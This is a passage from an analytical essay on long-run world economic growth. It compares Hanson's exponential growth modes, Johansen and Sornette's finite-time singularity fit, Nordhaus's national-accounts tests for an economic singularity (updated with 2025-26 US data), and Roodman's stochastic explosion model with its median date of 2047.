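Maddison later published estimates for earlier years, and De Long's method had not predicted them well. In Maddison's estimates, income per person fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 in 1500. In De Long's, it rose from $404 to $494 and then to $512. These gaps of 9% to 14% are small next to a 160-fold rise in output between 10,000 BC and 1500, but they make growth appear to speed up much more sharply in Maddison's estimates. On De Long's figures, the doubling time of output fell from about 1,070 years in the first millennium to 680 in the next five centuries. With Maddison's incomes and the same population, it fell from about 1,700 years to 500.

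Roodman notes that the quality and variety of goods also improved between 800 and 1800. He could not measure those gains, so he made no adjustment for new goods in any period. De Long reprinted the paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), remarking that his thinking had changed on several issues and that the estimates needed updating.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

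The economist Robin Hanson proposed that growth does not accelerate continuously. In his account, the economy grows at a roughly constant rate for a very long time, until a faster process that began small overtakes it. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted De Long's preferred series, new goods included, with a sum of exponentials:

y = c1·2^(t/D1) + c2·2^(t/D2) + c3·2^(t/D3) + c4·2^(t/D4)

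Each D is a doubling time, and each c sets the size of its term. A term with a short doubling time can be negligible for thousands of years and then dominate within a few generations.

A sum of four terms fitted well, but Hanson had trouble interpreting the third, which doubles every 58 years. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum. He therefore tried three terms joined by a CES formula, in which an extra parameter sets how abrupt each transition is. The table gives both fits, from his May 2000 revision. The gain in output is output at the end of a mode compared with what it would have been by then from the earlier terms alone.

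| Fit | Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 420-fold |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 180-fold |
| Sum | (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | 9-fold |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 79-fold so far |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 480-fold |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 190-fold |
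| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 590-fold so far |

Hanson reports average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output. They can hardly be errors in output itself, because De Long's output rises only 13% between the years 1 and 600, while a mode that doubles every 860 years would have grown by 62%. The comparison favours Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a simple hyperbola.

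The hunting mode rests on very little data. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Growing from 10,000 people to the 4 million alive in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, so those two figures alone give the fitted doubling time. Roodman doubts both replacements. The 10,000 comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern people descend, and other humans may have been alive at the time. The half million appears to be an arithmetic error, since the area and density in its source multiply to 9.65 million.

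### What substitution between modes means

Hanson's CES formula combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^q + y^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the ordinary sum. The fit gives q = 2.4 for hunting and farming and q = 0.094 for farming and industry. Hanson calls modes substitutes when q is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, so he concludes that farming mostly substituted for hunting, while industry complemented farming.

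When the two terms are equal, combining them at q = 2.4 gives 1.33 times either one, which is less than their sum. This makes sense for hunting and farming, which competed for the same land and labour. At q = 0.094, the combination is about 1,600 times either term. Hanson explains this by arguing that better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farming. But with a multiplier that large, the terms can't be the output of actual farms and factories, because those outputs would add up.

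His labels also differ from the usual ones. In the CES function for capital and labour, the exponent q is (σ−1)/σ, and inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, or equivalently when q is above 0. By that convention, farming and industry are weak substitutes, with a σ of about 1.1. A q of 2.4 is outside the range that ordinary production functions allow.

The exponent also sets the speed of the transition. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^q/(x^q + y^q). With Hanson's numbers, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three farming doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise by the same amount, or 68 industrial doubling times.

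Hanson's preferred model puts the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2020, with growth still climbing towards almost 12% a year. His parameters imply growth of nearly 6% in 2026, but the IMF forecasts 3.1%. Adding 0.7 points for new goods, to match De Long's measure, still leaves the forecast about two points below the model's figure.

Hanson looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before industry dominated the economy. His best candidate is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He cautiously suggests that the industrial mode is fundamentally a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists.

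Taken literally, the equations imply that every growth mode existed from the beginning. Roodman observes that the growth behind the industrial revolution would already have been under way, at an undetectable level, among our ape-like ancestors. If the term that doubles every 15 years is extended back from 1903 to 4700 BC, it halves 440 times, shrinking by a factor of more than 10^130. Hanson's account avoids this by supposing that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This is reasonable, but the equation he fitted does not include such a threshold.

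### Dating the next mode

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows beforehand and how much faster it grows afterwards. In the CES fit, the doubling time has shrunk by factors of about 160, 240 and 150. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

This estimate comes from three ratios, one of which relies on non-economic data. Hanson counts the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the growth mode before hunting. Without it, only two transitions remain. Fitting a sum of four exponentials to the same data gives doubling times for the next mode from about 18 days to four years. Much of the estimate's precision therefore comes from the choice of formula.

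Dating the transition was harder. Under the CES model, if the industrial mode delivers as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Matching the brain-growth mode instead gives 2072. Hanson then tried counting only the doublings that occur while each term is the largest. Farming had about 7.6 of these, and the same number of industrial doublings, at 6.3 years each from 2020, gives 2067. The hunting mode gives 2075 and the brain mode 2120. The sum of exponentials adds 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Three of these ten dates had already passed when he wrote, and only the counting method he added puts every date in the future.

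He concluded that the world would probably see a new mode within a century, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In his illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list announcement from June, put the next acceleration about 50 years away, with a doubling time between one month and four years. His essay in The Hubbub, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), put it about 70 years away, with a doubling time of seven to sixteen days.

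Hanson checked his models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, and De Long's series shows 37-fold. Part of this agreement comes from the adjustment for new goods, which accounts for a factor of two in the 37 and assumes the same pace before and after 1900. The CES model, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. It got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that timing is less reliable than growth rates, which weakens a forecast of when the next mode will arrive. The check also covers only growth after a transition had begun, so it can't show whether the method would have predicted a new mode.

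### A power law with waves

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who worked at a geophysics institute in Los Angeles, had studied stock-market crashes and the way materials break. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied the same mathematics to human history. They began with the hyperbola and added waves:

p = (T − t)^(−1/B)·[b + c·cos(ω·log(T − t) + φ)]

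Here p is population, T is the explosion date, and b, c, ω and φ are constants that set the size, spacing and position of the waves. The fit also included an additive constant, which came out at about zero. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, the waves get shorter as T approaches. In this fit, each wave is about 2.8 times shorter than the last, so if one peak comes 280 years before T, the next two come about 100 and 36 years before T.

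They fitted this to United Nations population estimates from the year 0 to 1998. Without waves, the best fit put the explosion in 2078. Adding waves cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056, although another solution with a somewhat worse fit gave 2079. To test the result's stability, they added or removed a few points at either end of the data, and seven versions gave 2052 ± 10.

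That range is narrower than the evidence justifies. The seven versions share most of their points, so they would be expected to agree. The range excludes an eighth version, which stopped in 1970 and gave a significantly different fit. The series is also short, with only three points before 1500, and the formula has seven adjustable numbers. Three of these are calculated from the other four using the data, so they still help the curve to fit, although Johansen and Sornette say they should not count as free.

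They say in their abstract that economic output points to the same date, but they never estimated a date from De Long's GDP series. They set the end date at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn, plotted the data, and found the match satisfactory each time. Their curve isn't quite the usual hyperbola, because the logarithm of output follows the power law, rather than output itself. Hanson's best hyperbola for a longer version of the same series reaches infinity in 2004. If dates more than half a century apart can all look acceptable, the output data don't determine the date very well.

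The other economic evidence came from share prices. For the Dow Jones index, extended back to 1790, they used a more elaborate formula and rejected most of the fits because their parameters looked unreasonable. The best of the remaining five gave a date of 2053. In this fit, the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

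Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity as a change of regime, not a moment when anything would become infinite. In physics, a singularity in an equation often marks such a change, as when a substance boils or a material snaps, and friction and the finite size of the system keep the real quantities finite. They thought that the peak in population growth around 1970, some 80 years before the predicted date, showed that the change had already begun. The possible outcomes they considered included a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets followed by another acceleration.

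This reading fits the slowdown better than a literal forecast does, but it is hard to test, because continued acceleration would have fitted the curve and the slowdown counts as the curve rounding off. The date also gives no basis for predicting which of these very different outcomes to expect.

### One curve or several

The two approaches disagree most clearly about what happens between transitions. On a hyperbola, growth should keep speeding up as the economy expands, even in the middle of the farming era. In a sequence of exponentials, it should stay roughly constant for thousands of years and then rise to a new level. De Long's preferred series gives these doubling times:

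| Period | Output at start (billions) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | $0.37 | 11,000 |
| 5000–4000 BC | $0.51 | 1,700 |
| 4000–3000 BC | $0.77 | 960 |
| 3000–2000 BC | $1.59 | 1,080 |
| 2000–1000 BC | $3.02 | 930 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | $6.35 | 650 |
| 1–1000 | $18.5 | 1,070 |
| 1000–1500 | $35.3 | 680 |
| 1500–1800 | $58.7 | 190 |
| 1800–1900 | $175 | 38 |
| 1900–1950 | $1,103 | 26 |
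| 1950–2000 | $4,082 | 15 |

From 4000 BC to AD 1000 the figures look like a growth mode, because the doubling time shows no steady fall. Output rose 46-fold, which under hyperbolic growth should have cut the doubling time to about a seventh if B were 0.5 and to a forty-sixth if B were 1. But after 1000 the doubling time falls in every period for a thousand years, as hyperbolic growth predicts. Hanson can match this only with an extra mode or a transition lasting centuries. The early plateau in doubling time is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates of ancient populations could easily be wrong by half or more.

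Both descriptions can fit the full record because Hanson's steps lie close to a hyperbola. In his CES model, output doubled 7.6 times in the farming mode, and growth then became about 2^7.2 times faster. Dividing 7.2 by 7.6 gives a B of about 0.95 for that transition, and the same calculation for hunting and farming gives 0.89. A hyperbola with B a little below 1 therefore runs through all the steps, and only accurate data from the middle of a step could distinguish the two descriptions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that growth since the industrial revolution has been dramatically faster, but leaves open whether continuous acceleration or a new mode explains it.

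Commenters on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post that argues for separate growth modes, debated the question using British data. Britain's output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then to the early 1900s. Even the earlier rate doubles output in a little over a century, far faster than in other farming societies, so it is hard to say which mode Britain was in. The post's defender conceded that this favoured a smoother model. But he made the good point that income per head in Britain and the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries, whereas under hyperbolic growth it should have accelerated. A critic replied that British income per head grew more than twice as fast in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth, although he agreed that a hyperbola would have implied growth about four times as fast.

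The slowdown in growth since the 1960s fits a mode that has reached its full growth rate better than it fits a hyperbola. It doesn't support Hanson's preferred version, in which growth was expected to keep rising.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson has since proposed a test from much earlier history. He predicts that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to nearly the full farming-era rate 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He thinks recent archaeology supports this. But that transition is far longer than the 2,400 years his own fit implies, and a hyperbola would also produce gradual acceleration.

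A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel's case for a single phase change, complains that writers on both sides rarely measure quality of fit systematically. One critic of *Phase transitions and AGI* suggested fitting both models to the data available at the start of each century, using each to assign probabilities to growth over the next hundred years, and adding up the scores. He guessed that the hyperbola would score better. The defender wasn't sure, and said that such a result might not change his mind.

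## 2015 to 2021: Nordhaus looks for acceleration in the national accounts

Kremer's feedback loop weakened because families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machines don't have this limitation, since an economy can turn as much of its output into new machines as it chooses to save. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus built a growth model to study whether machines could restart the acceleration and, if so, which economic statistics would change first. He tested the model's predictions on US data and revised the tests in Nordhaus (2017), which has the same title.

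Nordhaus had a good reason not to extrapolate a curve. Computing is only a small part of the economy, although people who expect a singularity often extend its trend, a 53% annual fall in the cost of a standard computation from 1940 to 2014. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, and consumers also need physical goods such as food. If nothing can replace those other inputs, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and further progress in it makes less and less difference to total output.

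Productivity can speed up for many reasons, so faster output growth alone wouldn't show that capital is taking over from labour. Nordhaus therefore looked for a combination of changes that his model predicts when this happens.

### Capital that improves while labour does not

On the supply side, output comes from capital K and labour L through the CES function, with one change. Technology now multiplies capital alone:

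Y = [a·(E·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Nordhaus uses K for information capital and L for every other input. E is the efficiency of capital, which rises at a constant rate h. E·K is effective capital, in which a computer that is twice as fast counts as two computers. People save a constant fraction of output and invest it in more capital.

Output growth is then a weighted average:

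growth of Y = k·(h + growth of K) + (1−k)·(growth of L)

The weight k is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive economy, it equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers.

In the CES function, each input's share is its own term divided by everything inside the bracket. Dividing capital's share by labour's gives

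k/(1−k) = [a/(1−a)]·(E·K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Effective capital per worker, E·K/L, keeps rising, so everything depends on the sign of the exponent.

If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and the capital share rises towards 100%. Labour's term eventually becomes negligible, and output becomes proportional to E·K. Output per machine then rises at rate h. Since a fixed fraction of output goes into new machines, the growth rate of the machine stock also rises at rate h. With h at 10%, that growth rate doubles about every seven years, even though technology improves at a constant rate.

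This curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike the hyperbolas in earlier sections. Its growth rate eventually becomes roughly proportional to the logarithm of output, which rises more slowly than any positive power of output. Because the curve has no explosion date, Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the capital share falls towards zero. Labour then limits output, however good the machines become. Suppose σ is 0.5, a is 0.3, and effective capital, labour and output all start at 1. Infinite capital would raise output only to 1/0.7, or 1.43. Once the economy nears that limit, output can grow only as fast as the workforce.

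At σ = 1, the capital share and the long-run growth rate stay constant. If the capital share is 30% and h is 10%, output per worker would grow by 4.3% a year.

### What consumers would have to buy

Growth could rise even if production stays the same, because consumers spend more of their money on whatever is improving fastest. Nordhaus imagines an economy with two products, information and handicrafts. Productivity grows quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts, so information keeps getting relatively cheaper.

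The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution in demand, which measures how readily consumers switch between information and handicrafts. If it is above 1, consumers respond to cheaper information by spending a larger share of their budget on it, and overall growth approaches the growth rate of the information sector. Nordhaus calls this case "growth euphoria". If it is below 1, they spend a growing share on handicrafts, which holds overall growth down. The economist William Baumol called this drift of spending towards stagnant industries "cost disease".

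The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes each year by roughly

(σ − 1)·(difference in productivity growth)

With σ at 1.25 and a difference of 10 points, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Nordhaus applies this to computers, which made up about 2.0% of spending in 2000. The formula gives a share of 2.6% for 2010, almost exactly the actual figure. But an extra 0.6% of spending on something that improves by 10% a year adds only 0.06 points to annual growth.

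Growth from consumers shifting their spending toward information also has a ceiling. Once they spend everything on information, consumption grows only as fast as productivity in that sector. Unbounded acceleration has to come from the supply side, where output becomes capital that produces more output.

The evidence on spending weighs slightly against euphoria. Nordhaus compared price changes with changes in spending for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose relative prices rose tended to take a larger share of spending, as in cost disease. The relationship is weak, and after 1990 it reverses but is not statistically distinguishable from zero. He estimates that shifts in spending have slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

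### Why a takeover by capital is slow

Nordhaus simulated the supply side with constant labour, σ = 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more efficient each year. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%.

A rough calculation shows why this takes so long. If the capital share has to rise from 30% to 90%, the ratio of capital's share to labour's must rise from 3/7 to 9, a factor of 21. At σ = 1.25 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.2, so effective capital per worker must rise by a factor of 21^5, or about 4 million. At 13% growth a year, with 10 points from better machines and about 3 from having more of them, that takes around 125 years. The simulation is faster partly because rising output funds increasing investment, so the growth rate of effective capital doesn't stay at 13%.

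The answer depends heavily on σ. The same rise in the capital share takes about 275 years if σ is 1.1, 75 years if it is 1.5, and 50 years if it is 2. Economists would have trouble using the data to narrow down σ within this range.

Wages also rise rapidly in the simulation, because each worker has a huge amount of capital to work with. By year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although labour's share of income is close to zero. This result depends on treating all workers alike. If information capital could perfectly replace unskilled workers, their wages would fall along with the price of machines. Nordhaus gives the example of the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who earned a premium for being able to add several columns of figures at once until mechanical calculators arrived.

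### The tests

The first version of Nordhaus's paper had six tests, four of which failed, according to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog. The 2017 revision also has six, but it drops wage growth and the price of capital goods relative to wages, and adds the value of σ and a check on measurement. The table lists all eight.

| Indicator | Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result | Implied date |
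|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour | Above 1 | 1948–2014, plus earlier studies | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth | Rising | TFP, 1890–2014 | Failed: peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Capital share | Rising | 1948–2015 | Passed: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital-output ratio | Rising ever faster | Private capital, 1960–2012 | Failed: fell slowly | – |
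| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising | 1960–2012 | Passed, slowly | More than 100 years away |
| TFP outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss improvements in computers | 1987–2014 | Failed: no general acceleration | – |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages (2015 only) | Falling ever faster | 1960–2012 | Failed | – |
| Real wage growth (2015 only) | Rising | 1960–2013 | Failed: slowed after 2000 | – |

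Four of the six tests therefore gave no support in either version, though one of the four in 2017 was ambiguous rather than a failure. Nordhaus (2021), published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, keeps the conclusion that the singularity is not near.

I would single out σ, but the evidence on it is worse for the singularity than "ambiguous" suggests.

Nordhaus's estimates of σ depend on what he assumes about technology. For 1948 to 2014, he gets 1.08 if technology favours neither input and 0.66 if it steadily favours one of them. The second assumption matches his singularity model, in which technology steadily favours capital. All six of his estimates under that assumption are below 1, ranging from 0.48 to 0.85, though some are too imprecise to rule out 1.

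Information capital looked like more promising evidence of acceleration for a while. Nordhaus calculates an elasticity of 1.57 for information-processing equipment over 1929 to 2015, so its share of the capital stock rose as its price fell. For 2000 to 2015 the elasticity is only 0.71, and for computers it is 0.60.

The two tests that passed yield dates only if their slow trends are extended. The capital share was about 40% in 2015 and, rising 0.47 percentage points a year, would take another 85 years to reach 80%. Information equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, together rose from 4.6% of private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. At that growth rate they would reach 80% around 2150.

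Both dates use a capital share of 80% as the threshold because growth passes 20% at that share in the simulation. But the simulated capital improves by 10% a year. With slower progress, growth would still be well below 20% when the capital share reached 80%, so even if the model is right, these dates are probably too early.

### The same indicators in 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth has recovered a little since Nordhaus wrote, but it isn't unusually fast. TFP in US private businesses outside farming grew by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). It grew by an average of 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 but below the 1.3% from 2000 to 2007. Single years are a poor guide, since the annual figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) range from 3.9% in 2021 to −1.1% in 2022.

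The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 2.1% over the full year. Growth has averaged 2.2% since late 2019, above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but below the 2.7% of 2000 to 2007.

The capital share has moved much more. Labour received 63.9% of nonfarm business output in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it received 53.0%, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which put the capital share at 47.0%. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had reported an even lower labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter, so a later revision must have raised that figure.

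The non-labour share has therefore risen by about 0.41 points a year since 2000, close to the pace Nordhaus used. If that continues, it will reach 80% around 2107. The rise was faster in the most recent year, when labour's share fell by 1.6%, or almost 0.9 points, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). At that pace, the non-labour share would reach 80% around 2065. A single year is a weak basis for a projection, but the forty-year gap between the two dates shows how imprecise dates based on this indicator are.

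The model's mechanism also probably does not explain the rise. With σ at 1.25, effective capital per hour of work would have to have grown about 9% a year to produce the change in shares since 2000. Measured capital per hour grew about 2.3% a year, and attributing all TFP growth to better capital would add only around 2 points. So either σ is nearer 1.6 or something else has reduced labour's share. GDN Online mentions weaker unions and the move of manufacturing jobs overseas, both of which began long before the recent progress in AI.

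The capital-output ratio has stopped rising on the official measure of capital input. Output per unit of capital, which is the inverse of the ratio, grew by 0.1% a year from 2019 to 2025 and fell by 0.1% in 2025. It fell by 0.7% a year both in the 1990s and from 2000 to 2007, so the ratio was rising in those periods. Nordhaus found a falling ratio in the 1990s because he measured the stock of capital. The official measure weights each asset by what it would cost to rent, which gives more weight to computers and other assets that wear out or lose value quickly. The measures differ for the 1990s, but neither shows the accelerating rise that the model predicts.

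Information capital still accounts for a rising share of the growth in capital services. In 2024, the latest year with detailed figures, capital services grew 2.7%. Intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of that growth, and information-processing equipment contributed 0.3 points, down from 0.5 in 2019. Together they made up about 70% of the growth, up from 63% in 2019. These shares aren't directly comparable with Nordhaus's 10.1%, which is a share of the capital stock.

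The evidence on the price of capital goods relative to wages is only indirect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that firms use more capital per hour when wages rise relative to the price of capital. Capital per hour grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 3.4% from 2000 to 2007, which doesn't suggest that capital is getting cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate.

Wages show no acceleration either. Hourly compensation rose by 1.0% more than consumer prices in the year to the third quarter of 2026, after rising slightly less than prices in the year to the second quarter. In Nordhaus's figures, which he adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell, private-sector wages grew by 2.6% a year in the 1990s and 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2013. Productivity, wages and the capital share speed up together in his model, but only the capital share is rising quickly in the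 United States.

### Whether a sudden change would give any warning

These indicators change gradually in the model because Nordhaus assumes a constant σ and a constant rate of progress. If a new kind of machine could suddenly do most of the work that had needed people, σ would jump, and earlier figures would not reflect it at all. Nordhaus sees no reason why σ should stay constant.

He also gives an example that supports this objection. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one pilot to none, as in a drone, makes it infinite. Someone with data only on the first step would see an ordinary productivity gain and could not infer the second.

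The best reply is that a sudden invention can have a gradual effect on the economy. Firms took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity, and new machines take time to build. Nordhaus expects "warning signals" before nearly all income goes to capital.

The share formula can be used to estimate how much warning they would give. In the extreme case, machines become perfect substitutes for workers tomorrow, so σ is infinite and the exponent is 1. If capital's share starts at today's 47% and effective capital per worker grows by 13% a year, the share would reach 62% after five years and 90% after about 19. At first it would rise by about 3 points a year, about seven times its average pace since 2000, so the change would be easy to notice.

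That calculation still assumes effective capital grows at a steady 13% a year. If new software could make existing computers and robots far more productive within months, effective capital would jump and there could be very little warning. The accounts can therefore show whether a takeover by capital is already under way, and at present they mostly suggest that it isn't, but they are much weaker evidence about when one might begin. Nordhaus's estimate of a century or more holds only if future machines replace workers about as gradually as past ones did.

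## 2020: a model of random growth and its median date of 2047

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied the long record of world output rather than the recent national accounts in which Nordhaus had looked for acceleration. He was seeking an "outside view", Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before. An inside view starts from the details of the case. Roodman gives a reasonable inside view in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. In his outside view, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047.

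### Shocks that carry forward

Most earlier researchers solved the growth equation and fitted the resulting curve to the data. This method treats each gap between the data and the curve as a separate error. If a plague cuts output in 1350, the curve still gives the same figure for 1400. But in the theory behind the curve, growth depends on output, so a smaller economy should also grow more slowly for a long time afterwards.

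Kremer's regressions come closer to the theory, because they explain growth over each interval from population at the start of it. Roodman finds an inconsistency there too. Suppose the model for five-year intervals is

growth over five years = s·y^B + δ + error

where δ is a constant and the errors are independent, with the same variance every time. If luck adds 10% to output in the first five years and B is 0.55, expected growth from s·y^B is about 5% higher in the next five. Part of the first error therefore turns up again in the second period, and the error over ten years is more complicated than the one the model started with. Least squares ignores this and gives ten-year data the same simple kind of error as five-year data. Strictly speaking, both assumptions can't be right.

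The problem gets worse as the gaps between figures get longer. In the series Roodman uses, the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. Over 5,000 years, a few lucky inventions can put one possible history far ahead of another, so the distribution of outcomes has a long upper tail. A method that assumes errors without such a tail will probably underestimate how often growth would take off early.

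### The equation

Roodman builds the shocks into the growth process itself. Over a very short time dt, output Y changes by

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + v·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is reinvestment, the output that society puts back into whatever makes it productive. The second term is depreciation when δ is negative, as tools wear out and people forget what they knew. Without the random term, the two terms would balance at an output of (−δ/s)^(1/B). An economy above that level would eventually explode, and one below it would shrink toward zero.

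The last term supplies the shocks. dW is a tiny random step, as likely to be up as down, and v sets the size of its effect. The steps partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of time and is ten times as large over a century as over a year.

Roodman chose the square-root-of-output term because it makes the equation solvable. It implies that shocks become a larger percentage of output as the economy grows. With his preferred estimates, a typical one-year shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. But in his data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. He warns that the term's fixed form may misjudge how random history has been, and for recent decades it seems to overstate the randomness several times over.

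To solve the equation, he replaces output with

X = Y^(−B)

This is the bracket in the solution of the plain growth equation, which reaches zero at the explosion. With shocks, X follows

dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where a, b and c are combinations of s, B, δ and v. X now drifts and jitters, and the jitters get smaller as it approaches zero. The mathematician William Feller studied this process in 1951, and economists later used it in finance. It has an exact formula for the probability of every value of X at any later date, and converting X back into Y gives the same for output. Most random equations of this kind have no such formula, so researchers have to approximate the probabilities by simulation.

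The formula comes in two versions, because the equation alone doesn't determine what happens when X hits zero. Either the path ends there, which means an explosion, or it bounces back. Roodman fits both versions, and the one in which paths end matches the data better in every sample.

### Fitting each step to the one before

For each pair of neighbouring figures, the formula calculates the probability density of the later output from the earlier output and the number of years between them. Roodman uses maximum likelihood to find the values of the four constants that make the whole sequence most likely. Uneven gaps need no special treatment, since the model uses the same random process for a gap of nine years as for one of 5,000.

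He checked the method on artificial histories, which he generated by running the equation forward from $1.6 billion in steps of a tenth of a year, using his preferred estimates, with a B of 0.552. He kept 36 figures from each history, with the same relative spacing as the real ones, and tried to recover B from them. The main text gives 10,000 histories, while according to a footnote he kept 1,000.

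The estimates from his method were right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Those from least squares, the older method, were noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.136, but only slightly biased, averaging 0.019 too high.

Roodman's method was bound to do well on the artificial histories, because his own equation had produced them. He acknowledges this and uses the test to measure how much precision the method adds. It adds that precision only if real history follows something like his equation.

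### What goes into the data

Roodman built a series going back to 1 million BCE, but he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because of language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before language, a new kind of handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants did. One set of constants can hardly describe growth both before and after that change.

Most of the population figures before 1500 come from the atlas that Kremer used, and Roodman quotes its defence of the early numbers: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." His assumption that incomes moved with population fails in at least one case, the Black Death. His estimate of income per head falls from $551 to $541 afterwards, although historians think European incomes rose.

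He gives uncertain figures less weight. If h is the margin of error as a fraction, an observation's weight is

1/(1 + 2h²)

An observation from 10,000 BCE, with h equal to 1, has a third of the weight of one from today. The weight rises to nearly half for the year 1, when h is 0.75, and to 0.89 by 1700. This is a fairly small discount for numbers that could be off by 100%.

Fitting the model separately to regions that had little contact before 1500 would have tested it independently, much as Kremer used isolated landmasses to test his. Roodman decided that the data couldn't support separate fits. Eurasia already dominates the world total, and the series for the Americas is too short and uncertain.

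### Four samples and four dates

He fitted the equation to four versions of the series, with and without the three oldest figures, and with either annual or ten-yearly data after 1950. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data from | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion date | Chance that a history starting at the first figure never explodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) | 98% |
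| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.629 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) | Almost 0% |

The dates in the table are projections from 2019 output. All four estimates of B are many standard errors above zero, and in each sample a statistical test rejects a version of the model with constant exponential growth. Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row. When B is 0.552, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

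The choice between annual and ten-yearly data moves the date by 19 years in the longer series and 26 in the shorter one. If the model were correct, this choice shouldn't matter much. Roodman suspects that annual data pull B down because they include recessions and recoveries, which the model can't represent. That is plausible, but annual data also include many more observations from the decades in which growth failed to speed up, and switching to ten-yearly data removes much of this evidence against the model.

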